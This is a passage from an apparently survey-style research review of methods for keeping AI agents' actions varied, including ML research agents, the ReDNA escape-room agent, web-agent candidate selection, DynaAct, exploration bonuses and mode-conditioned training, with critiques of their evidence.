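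That comparison was much less controlled. The AI Scientist completed all 100 steps, but AIDE completed 38 percent with GPT-5 and 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because its cloud service sometimes failed. Claude Code, the example of a narrow strategy, completed only 7 percent, often because the model ended the run early. So the broad agent also ran far more experiments. AIDE could edit only one file at a time, and it sometimes wrote components that the program never used. On two tasks, AIDE didn't improve on the baseline.

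The agents also used different language models, and the researchers selected the best of three runs by test score, which favors agents with erratic results. The 2026 version averages the runs and chooses each run's final program by validation score, then tests that program once.

The first AI Scientist tied for last place when it had the same model, editor and number of experiments as its rivals. The results probably changed more because of these controls than because diversity was defined differently. The 2026 measure closest to the old one was the average distance of programs from the center of their run, and its correlation with improvement was only 0.094, which was not significant.

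### Broadening the search when progress stalls

Zou and colleagues suggest that the value of breadth depends on how easy improvements are to find. A greedy agent can accumulate improvements quickly when many small changes help. It tends to get stuck when most changes fail, because it rejects any change that doesn't immediately raise the score, including a first step toward a better method.

The tasks were sorted by how much improvement the agents found relative to how much their programs had changed from the starting version. On the nine tasks with dense opportunities, where this ratio was high, Autoresearch had the best average, 0.349. On the nine sparse tasks it averaged 0.035, about half of AI Scientist v2's 0.067.

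This split is somewhat circular, since a task counts as dense partly because the agents did well on it. Almost all of the difference between the two agents on the nine sparse tasks comes from two of them, one on recognizing digits with misleading colors and one on learning from unlabeled images. Their averages on the other seven are nearly identical.

The researchers then built an agent, AdaptiveSearch, that starts greedily and broadens its search only after progress stalls, meaning the best score has risen by no more than 0.025 over the last 50 experiments. It then takes up to three of the best programs and develops each as a separate branch, working on them in turn. The first idea in each branch has to use a different mechanism from the first ideas in the other branches, and changing only the settings doesn't count.

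AdaptiveSearch averaged 0.208, ahead of both leaders. It came second on the dense tasks, with 0.345, and first on the sparse ones, with 0.071. But the researchers designed it after studying results on the same 18 tasks. After the switch, it also gets advice on whether to try deeper changes or return to a recent success. Part of that advice depends on the farthest distance any of the 324 earlier runs reached on the same task, which wouldn't be available for a new problem. The small lead therefore supports switching but doesn't show how much of the gain came from it.

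There is also a mathematical argument for the same pattern. In *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a task has K distinct research directions, of which G are competitive, and the agent can't tell them apart in advance. If it tries c different directions, its chance of including at least one competitive one is

P = 1 − C(K − G, c) / C(K, c)

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose there are 20 directions and the agent tries five. If ten are competitive, it finds at least one 98 percent of the time. If only one is, its chance is 25 percent, and each further direction adds 5 points. Extra breadth is worth little in the first case and a lot in the second. The formula assumes that the agent implements every idea faithfully and that a single attempt reveals how good a direction is.

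Choi and colleagues compared a system that chooses among explicit research ideas with AdaEvolve, a program that refines code directly, and found mixed results. The idea-based system scored higher on speeding up attention, a central computation in language models (90.5 versus 85.3), but lower on choosing training data (61.8 versus 82.7). The researchers suspect that the second task rewards careful adjustment of one recipe. Each score is an average of only three runs.

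### Varied ideas and varied code

The Kaggle study by Audran-Reiss and colleagues measured variety in the architectures an agent planned to use before it had run anything, and FML-bench, by Zou and colleagues, measured variety in the programs that had already run. Adding one line to a training formula can introduce a different mechanism but barely change the embedding of a large program, while a long rewrite can change the embedding a lot without changing the idea.

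The benchmarks also differ in their starting points. On MLE-bench, an agent has to build a solution from scratch, and if its only approach fails, it has nothing to submit. On FML-bench, it begins with working code, so a failed idea wastes only one experiment. Varied first drafts are therefore more valuable on MLE-bench as a safeguard against total failure.

Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, counted the ideas that agents actually tested, which is closer to action diversity than either measure. They used a language model to identify the ideas in 119 existing runs on training language models, designing chips and speeding up training. Runs that tested more new ideas in their second half tended to rank higher (correlation 0.53). On 9 of 10 tasks, the best run tested more of these late ideas than the worst. In 11 of the 16 cases where the same model attempted a task twice,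 the better attempt tested more of them.

Repetition explains part of the link between variety and better results. On the chip tasks, the fourth and later tries of an idea made up 36 percent of experiments but produced only 10 percent of the real gain. However, the researchers compared several statistics and highlighted the one that best separated good runs from bad, which tends to exaggerate a correlation. They also did not control how many new ideas each agent tried, so an agent that was already doing well may have found it easier to think of more.

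Progress can also slow over time even when variety changes little. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) sorted the methods proposed in ten research runs into families. The runs reached about 80 percent of their final score in the first quarter, which the paper calls the exploratory phase. The methods were only slightly more varied then than later, so the early gains may have occurred just because the easiest improvements came first.

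### Ideas the agent cannot carry out

An idea adds to the variety of actions only if the agent can turn it into a working experiment. In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated generating ideas from implementing them, using one model to write the code and another to supply ideas on request. On 51 MLE-bench competitions, ideas from one copy of Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised another copy's score from 50.6 to 58.5 out of 100. Ideas from the same model raised the score of Qwen3-8B, which is much weaker at coding, only from 25.4 to 28.0.

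Some of the benefit came from simply encouraging the programmer to continue. On 22 easier competitions, the stronger programmer scored 69.7 alone, 75.0 when the adviser only told it to keep improving its solution, and 80.1 when the adviser gave specific ideas. An agent that stops too early can therefore gain from further attempts even without new ideas.

Training can also narrow an agent's ideas to those it can already carry out. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes a system that learned from the results of executing its own research ideas. More than 90 percent of its ideas ran, and its average reward rose, but its best results did not improve. Its proposals had shifted toward simple ideas, while ideas with longer reasoning ran less often. This loss of variety could be harmful because in research, one excellent result can matter more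 than a good average.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect that as models become better programmers, varied ideas will matter less for guarding against coding failures and more for finding better methods. They say the second benefit was hard to evaluate because so many ideas failed during coding, and they suggest repeating the experiment with stronger models. The experiment used DeepSeek-R1, which current models far surpass at programming, so failures like the one with T5 are probably rarer now.

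## Methods that carry variety through to the action

An agent's alternatives can disappear before the model writes them down, when it chooses among them, or when every run ends in the same choice. Methods that try to preserve them change how the model generates candidates, change which candidates reach the selection rule, retrain the model, or give different candidates to different attempts. Most of the experiments measure task success, which can rise without the actions becoming more varied.

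### Generating options before judging them

ReDNA, the agent that *Beyond One Path* proposes for its escape-room puzzles, leaves the ordinary prompt in charge until the agent gets stuck. It then works as follows:

1. A program files every failure under the object involved. If the agent tries pest-control liquid on a beehive and fails, the command and the game's response go under "beehive". An identical failure raises a count instead of adding a new entry.
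2. The program also counts serious failures for each object, such as using a tool on it or entering a wrong code. Merely inspecting the object doesn't count. When one object's count reaches a threshold, a special prompt replaces the ordinary one.
3. The model proposes two to four different mechanisms from the stuck object, the surroundings and the tools in its bag. By design, this step leaves out the goal and the earlier failures.
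4. The model gets the goal and the failures back and picks one candidate that they don't rule out.

At the beehive, the candidates include making smoke with a newspaper and a lighter, and washing the hive away with a hose. The earlier failures suggest that disturbing the bees makes them angrier, so the model rejects the hose and chooses the smoke.

The chosen action must use a tool, enter a code or combine two tools. The agent cannot move to another location at this step, so ReDNA encourages trying a new mechanism on the stuck object more than switching to a different object. In the laundry puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had kept working on a rusty gate. With ReDNA, it found the passcode but still never used the dolly to move the machine.

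The researchers compared ReDNA with the ordinary agent and with EscapeAgent, an earlier design that keeps a list of unsolved tasks and proposes uses for each new tool.

| Model | Solutions, ordinary agent | EscapeAgent | ReDNA | Steps per attempt, ordinary → ReDNA | Originality, ordinary → ReDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27 of 56 | 35 | 38 | 26.3 → 40.2 | 2.65 → 2.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 37 | 41 | 26.9 → 32.8 | 2.76 → 2.62 |
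| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 23 | 29 | 36.2 → 45.3 | 2.26 → 2.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 34 | 36 | 33.8 → 36.5 | 2.76 → 2.71 |

ReDNA found the most solutions with every model. EscapeAgent achieved more than half of ReDNA's gain with each model without hiding anything from the model, although it needed more steps than ReDNA. When the researchers repeated the test three times at a temperature of 0.7, ReDNA stayed ahead, but its lead over the ordinary agent shrank from 19.6 to 11.3 percentage points with Claude and from 25.0 to 15.5 with Qwen.

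Originality scores fell for Claude and Qwen, the two models that already listed many ideas, and at a temperature of 0.7 they also fell for GPT-5.4. The researchers attribute this to the second phase filtering out inventive candidates that would not work and directing the agent toward a mechanism that might. This is plausible, but the changes are small, and the automated judge's originality scores agreed only moderately with people's. So ReDNA helped the agents find more working solutions but did not reliably make individual actions more unusual.

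An ablation, which removes one component at a time, shows how much the failure record contributes. GPT-5.4 found 27 solutions (48.2 percent) with the ordinary agent, 33 (58.9 percent) with the failure record alone, and 38 (67.9 percent) with both the record and the separation of generation from choice. The paper gives most of the credit to the separation, which fits the judge's scores for how fully the model explained its mechanisms. Those scores stayed at 2.73 with the record alone and rose to 3.26 with both parts. But the record accounts for six of the eleven extra solutions, so it mattered at least as much for the number of solutions.

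The two phases are also less separate than the design suggests, because both run in a single call to the model. The prompt asks for candidates first and gives the goal and failures further down, but the model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word, so it already has the goal and failures when it generates the candidates. It writes only a thought and an action, and may never list the candidates. The stuck object also reveals much of the goal, since a model told that the problem is a beehive can guess that the bees must be removed.

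In practice, ReDNA instructs the model to set information aside. This instruction may still help, and so may the demand for several different mechanisms, but the ablation does not separate their effects from the effect of hiding the goal. A direct test would keep the failure record and compare the current prompt with a two-call version whose first call omits the goal. The two-call version would add one call each time the agent got stuck.

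The researchers did use two calls in a separate test, in which GPT-5.4 listed unusual uses for everyday objects. The first call contained only the object. The second asked for creative uses and supplied ideas from earlier runs. Originality averaged 3.77 out of 5 with two calls and 2.91 with one. But the second call also gave the model a chance to revise its ideas and showed it what to avoid, so withholding information from the first call may not explain the gain. The test also did not carry out any of the ideas as actions in an environment.

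The escape-room puzzles forbid repeating an earlier solution, so their solution counts measure how well an agent finds a new solution when it has to. Without this rule, an agent with ReDNA might still start every run with the same solution.

### Requiring the candidates to differ

A simpler approach is to ask for different candidates and let an evaluator choose. In their prompt for web agents, Biré and colleagues ask the model for three candidates, each with its own reasoning, and tell it to use different types of action wherever more than one makes sense. If clicking a link and using the search bar are both reasonable, the model should propose one of each. If only clicking makes sense, it may propose several clicks, but each needs a different purpose.

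A program can easily check an action's type, but type is a poor guide to mechanism. In the escape-room puzzles, prying a gate with a crowbar and oiling it would both count as applying a tool. On a website, refreshing the page and starting over would add two types to a set of candidates but rarely help. Asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B for more candidates did not improve results. The agent completed 55.7 percent of tasks with three candidates, 53.9 percent with five and 54.5 percent with eight, while the average successful run grew from 9.7 to 13.4 steps. Biré and colleagues found that larger sets often contained filler such as refreshing or restarting. They also point out that the evaluator was trained on sets of three.

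The prompt also did not ensure that the right action was among the three candidates. On a difficult flight search, the researchers used a successful run by GPT-4.1 as a reference and checked whether Qwen's candidates included that run's actions. The reference action was missing in 50.3 percent of steps. The evaluator chose it in 13.6 percent and passed over it in 36.2 percent. Other routes may have worked, so these figures probably overstate the errors, but they suggest that missing good candidates were at least as serious a problem as the evaluator's mistakes.

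The evaluator needs a lot of training data, in this case 15,112 recorded runs. A method that needs no trained evaluator is to have the same model choose among its three candidates in a second call, which raised Qwen's success rate from 38.8 to 44.6 percent. When GPT-4.1 chose instead, the rate reached 54.3 percent, nearly as high as with the trained evaluator. The study did not compare its prompt with a plain request for three actions, so it is unknown how much the instruction to vary them contributed.

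*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) requires candidates to differ from an action the agent has already drafted. On two of its four benchmarks, a second model call asks for a few alternatives. The prompt favors different kinds of action, or the same kind applied to different objects, over paraphrases. The model may return an empty list, so it need not invent an alternative when there isn't a good one. On the other two benchmarks, ordinary code builds the alternatives from the list of permitted commands.

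A predictor then estimates what each candidate would do. The full system corrects these predictions with rules learned from earlier actions, for example that an object cools only if the agent is standing at an open refrigerator. One control uses the same drafting and prediction steps but does not let the learned rules influence the choice. The table gives success rates for agents whose prompts include no memory of earlier tasks.

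| Agent | ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 | ScienceWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent, one action at a time | 33.6% | 46.3% | 55.6% | 41.1% |
| Predictor without learned rules | 42.5% | 44.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Full system | 66.4% | 76.1% | 64.4% | 71.1% |

Without the learned rules, comparing predicted outcomes helped in two cases and hurt in two. A predictor that shares the model's mistaken assumptions has no basis for ranking the right alternative higher. In one household task, the agent had to cool a mug it was holding, but the refrigerator was across the kitchen. The control, which lacked the learned rules, predicted that cooling would work, got the response "Nothing happens", and never recovered. The full system had learned from examples with bread and lettuce that it had to be at the refrigerator to cool something,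 so it walked there first and finished in ten steps.

Wang and colleagues record when a learned rule changes what the agent does, though they do not measure action diversity. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on ALFWorld, the agent made 707 decisions under such rules and executed an action other than its draft in 324 of them, so the alternatives did reach the environment. The method needs only two model calls per decision on ALFWorld, because code writes the candidates and one call predicts all their outcomes, but about six on ScienceWorld.

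A selection program can also reward difference directly. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DynaAct*, apply this idea to reasoning problems, so their "actions" are instructions for the next step of a solution, such as looking for a pattern. They extracted 40,822 such instructions from a large collection of problems. At each step, the program selects a set A of five that scores well on

F(A) = α log Σ exp(e(s)·e(a)) + β Σ min (1 − e(a)·e(b))

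Here e(s) and e(a) are embeddings of the current state and of an instruction, and their product estimates how useful the instruction would be. The first sum therefore rewards usefulness. The second adds up the distances from each instruction a to its nearest neighbor b in the set. Zhao and colleagues set α to 0.9 and β to 0.1.

Suppose a program uses this formula to choose two options for the stuck gate. The crowbar has a usefulness of 0.9, the spade 0.85 and the oil 0.6. The crowbar and spade are similar, only 0.1 apart, while the crowbar and oil are 0.8 apart. The program takes the crowbar first because it is the most useful. Adding the spade gives a total of 1.43 and adding the oil gives 1.47, so the program takes the oil second, whereas without the diversity term it would take the spade. If the oil's usefulness were only 0.4, its total would fall to 1.40 and the program would choose the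 spade. With this formula, the program can choose a somewhat less useful option if it is different enough from the first.

Zhao and colleagues argue that F has diminishing returns, meaning that an option adds less to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. This property would guarantee good results from picking one option at a time, but their proof fails for the diversity term. Suppose the plank is also 0.1 from each of the other levers and every lever is 0.8 from the oil. Adding the spade to the crowbar and oil lowers the sum of distances from 1.6 to 1.0, while adding it to the crowbar, plank and oil raises the sum from 1.0 to 1.1. The spade adds more to the larger set because that set already contains two near-copies. The program can still choose good sets, but the guarantee doesn't apply.

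In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, accuracy on MATH-500 was 61.0 percent with the full formula and 53.8 percent without the diversity term. On the hardest problems in that set, the share of instruction pairs that counted as dissimilar rose from 0.49 to 0.73, and accuracy rose from 24.6 to 31.3 percent. The researchers did not repeat the runs to estimate random variation. Giving usefulness and diversity equal weight lowered accuracy to 55.4 percent, so the best results came from giving diversity a small weight.

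The selection adds little time. The full version took 57.6 seconds per problem, compared with 56.9 for a version that chose the five instructions with the highest estimated usefulness. Most of the time goes into the later tree search, which makes the method about 34 times slower than a single reasoning trace. The search picks one instruction at each step by its estimated value. The study measures variety among the five candidates, but repeated runs might still choose the same one.

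### Training the agent to try more

Training can make variety part of a model's usual behavior, whereas a prompt has to ask for it at every decision. Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Gemma models on the reasoning and actions they produced in bandit games. They credited each button press with its own reward and those that followed. This matters for exploration because trying an unfamiliar button can lower the current reward but raise the total. For example, a press that earns 0.2 less now but reveals a button that yields 0.1 more per turn than the old favorite gains 4 over the next 40 turns.

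The training increased exploration and narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but the models' exploration was still suboptimal. Schmied and colleagues therefore tested other ways to make the models explore. One was ε-greedy selection, in which a program usually takes the preferred action but picks one at random with a small probability ε. This guarantees some variety regardless of the reasoning trace, but it also makes the agent take some actions that it has good reason to avoid.

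An exploration bonus puts the incentive into the reward itself. In its simplest form, the agent receives

r′ = r + b

the first time it tries an action, and the ordinary reward r after that. If a familiar button pays 0.60 on average and the agent expects 0.45 from an untried one, any bonus above 0.15 makes the untried button more attractive on the current turn. With ten buttons, the agent can collect the bonus at most ten times, so for most of a 50-turn game the ordinary rewards decide.

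A bonus for new actions will almost certainly increase action coverage, because it rewards coverage directly. Any benefit must therefore be measured in the ordinary rewards, without the bonus. In the short games with twenty buttons, the two larger untrained models lost less reward than a rule that tried every button, so training them to cover everything could have made them worse. The bonus also needs a sensible definition of a new action. Otherwise, an agent on a website could collect it indefinitely by clicking the same button at slightly different coordinates.

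During training, *State-OPD* samples additional complete responses, each with a new reasoning trace, at states where the agent is uncertain. Resampling only the final command would add little variety, since a finished trace usually determines the command. On ALFWorld, the trained agents succeeded more often and got stuck in loops of failed commands less often, which suggests that they recover better within a run. These results don't show whether separate runs from the same state choose different actions.

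Mode-conditioned reinforcement learning is meant to produce that second kind of variety. During training, each prompt includes a label for an approach, or mode, and the model learns to solve the problem using that approach. In the gate example, one label could stand for leverage and another for lubrication. Ordinary reinforcement learning shifts probability toward whichever approach gets slightly more reward, until the other almost disappears. With labels, the model can become very predictable within each approach and still use either one when given its label.

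This works only if the model keeps following the labels. If prying the gate open earns more reward under both labels, training may teach the model to pry regardless of the label. The reward therefore has to depend partly on following the label, or the training examples for each label have to use different approaches. Someone also has to define the modes so that they differ in ways that matter to the task. Separate labels for two prying tools would not help if the hinge is rusted and the choice of tool makes no difference.

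### Giving different candidates to different attempts

A varied set of candidates still leads to repetitive actions if every run executes the same one. A program can avoid this by assigning candidates to runs in advance. In mode-conditioned sampling, the program divides the runs among the labels, for example two for leverage and two for lubrication, instead of letting the model's probabilities determine the split.

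Suppose 70 percent of stuck gates need leverage and 30 percent need lubrication. An attempt with the right mechanism succeeds half the time, one with the wrong mechanism never succeeds, and a failed attempt does no damage.

| How the program assigns the mechanism | Success with one attempt | Success with four attempts and a reliable check |
|---|---|---|
| Always leverage | 35% | 66% |
| Leverage with a probability of 90 percent | 33% | 69% |
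| Half leverage, half lubrication | 25% | 75% |

The order reverses between the two columns. With a single attempt, the agent does best by choosing the mechanism most often right, and deliberate variety lowers its chance of success. With four attempts, it does better to divide them between the mechanisms, since a third or fourth try at prying adds less than a first try with the oil. The best split here, three tries at prying and one with the oil, succeeds 76 percent of the time.

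The figures in the second column also depend on the agent knowing which attempt worked. This is easy to check when the task is to open a gate, but four computer programs or research reports may all look finished. If the agent had to submit one of its four results without being able to tell them apart, its success rate would fall to the figure in the first column. An imperfect check would give a rate between the two.

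In *PlanDiv*, the program could try eight movements from each starting position because the robots were simulated. A physical robot would need eight identical setups, a way to reset the scene, or a simulator accurate enough to identify the best movement beforehand.

A web agent can also either rank candidates or make several attempts. Biré and colleagues found that two ordinary runs per task, counted as a success if either one worked, did about as well as one run with their trained evaluator. The evaluator also made results more consistent from run to run. This consistency helps a user who gets one attempt, but it is less useful to someone who can run the agent several times and recognize a success, because a second run is more likely to fail on the same tasks as the first. These figures describe variation in outcomes, so they don't show how often the agent issued the same commands.

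The same researchers used varied actions to collect training data for their evaluator. In the first round, the agent executed its first candidate half the time and otherwise picked one of the other two at random. If the three candidates are truly different, this gives an effective number of 2.8 actions per state, compared with 1 for an agent that always executes its first candidate. Even the failures were useful, because the evaluator needed examples of both good and bad choices. In later rounds, the agent always took the highest-scoring candidate, so it benefited from the earlier variety without having to act at random.

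An agent can also keep exploring selectively while it works. Wang and colleagues let their agent run an experiment only if at least two plausible outcomes would lead to different next actions and the information isn't already available. Trying the spade after the crowbar would rarely pass this test, because the agent would probably do the same thing next whatever the result. Trying the oil might pass, because the result would indicate whether the hinge was the problem.

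The test used a grid game with a locked door and three keys. The red key matches the door but never opens it. The blue key opens it for the first 20 episodes, and then the green key replaces it without notice. Some versions add other surprises, such as a box that the agent can lift only after closing the door. In two of these versions, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 79.2 percent of 240 episodes with the full system and 0.4 percent without the experiments. It solved 70.0 percent of episodes before the switch of keys and 88.3 percent after it, so it could abandon a rule that had stopped working.

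The researchers designed these versions so that the model's usual assumptions would fail, which explains the very low score without experiments. In a version with fewer surprises, the control without learned rules solved about half the episodes, and the full system solved about 80 percent. The experiments used an average of 4.4 of the 24 moves allowed per episode. An extra move in a grid game has almost no consequences, but Wang and colleagues note that some experiments in real environments would be expensive or impossible to undo, and would need explicit limits on risk or a person's approval.
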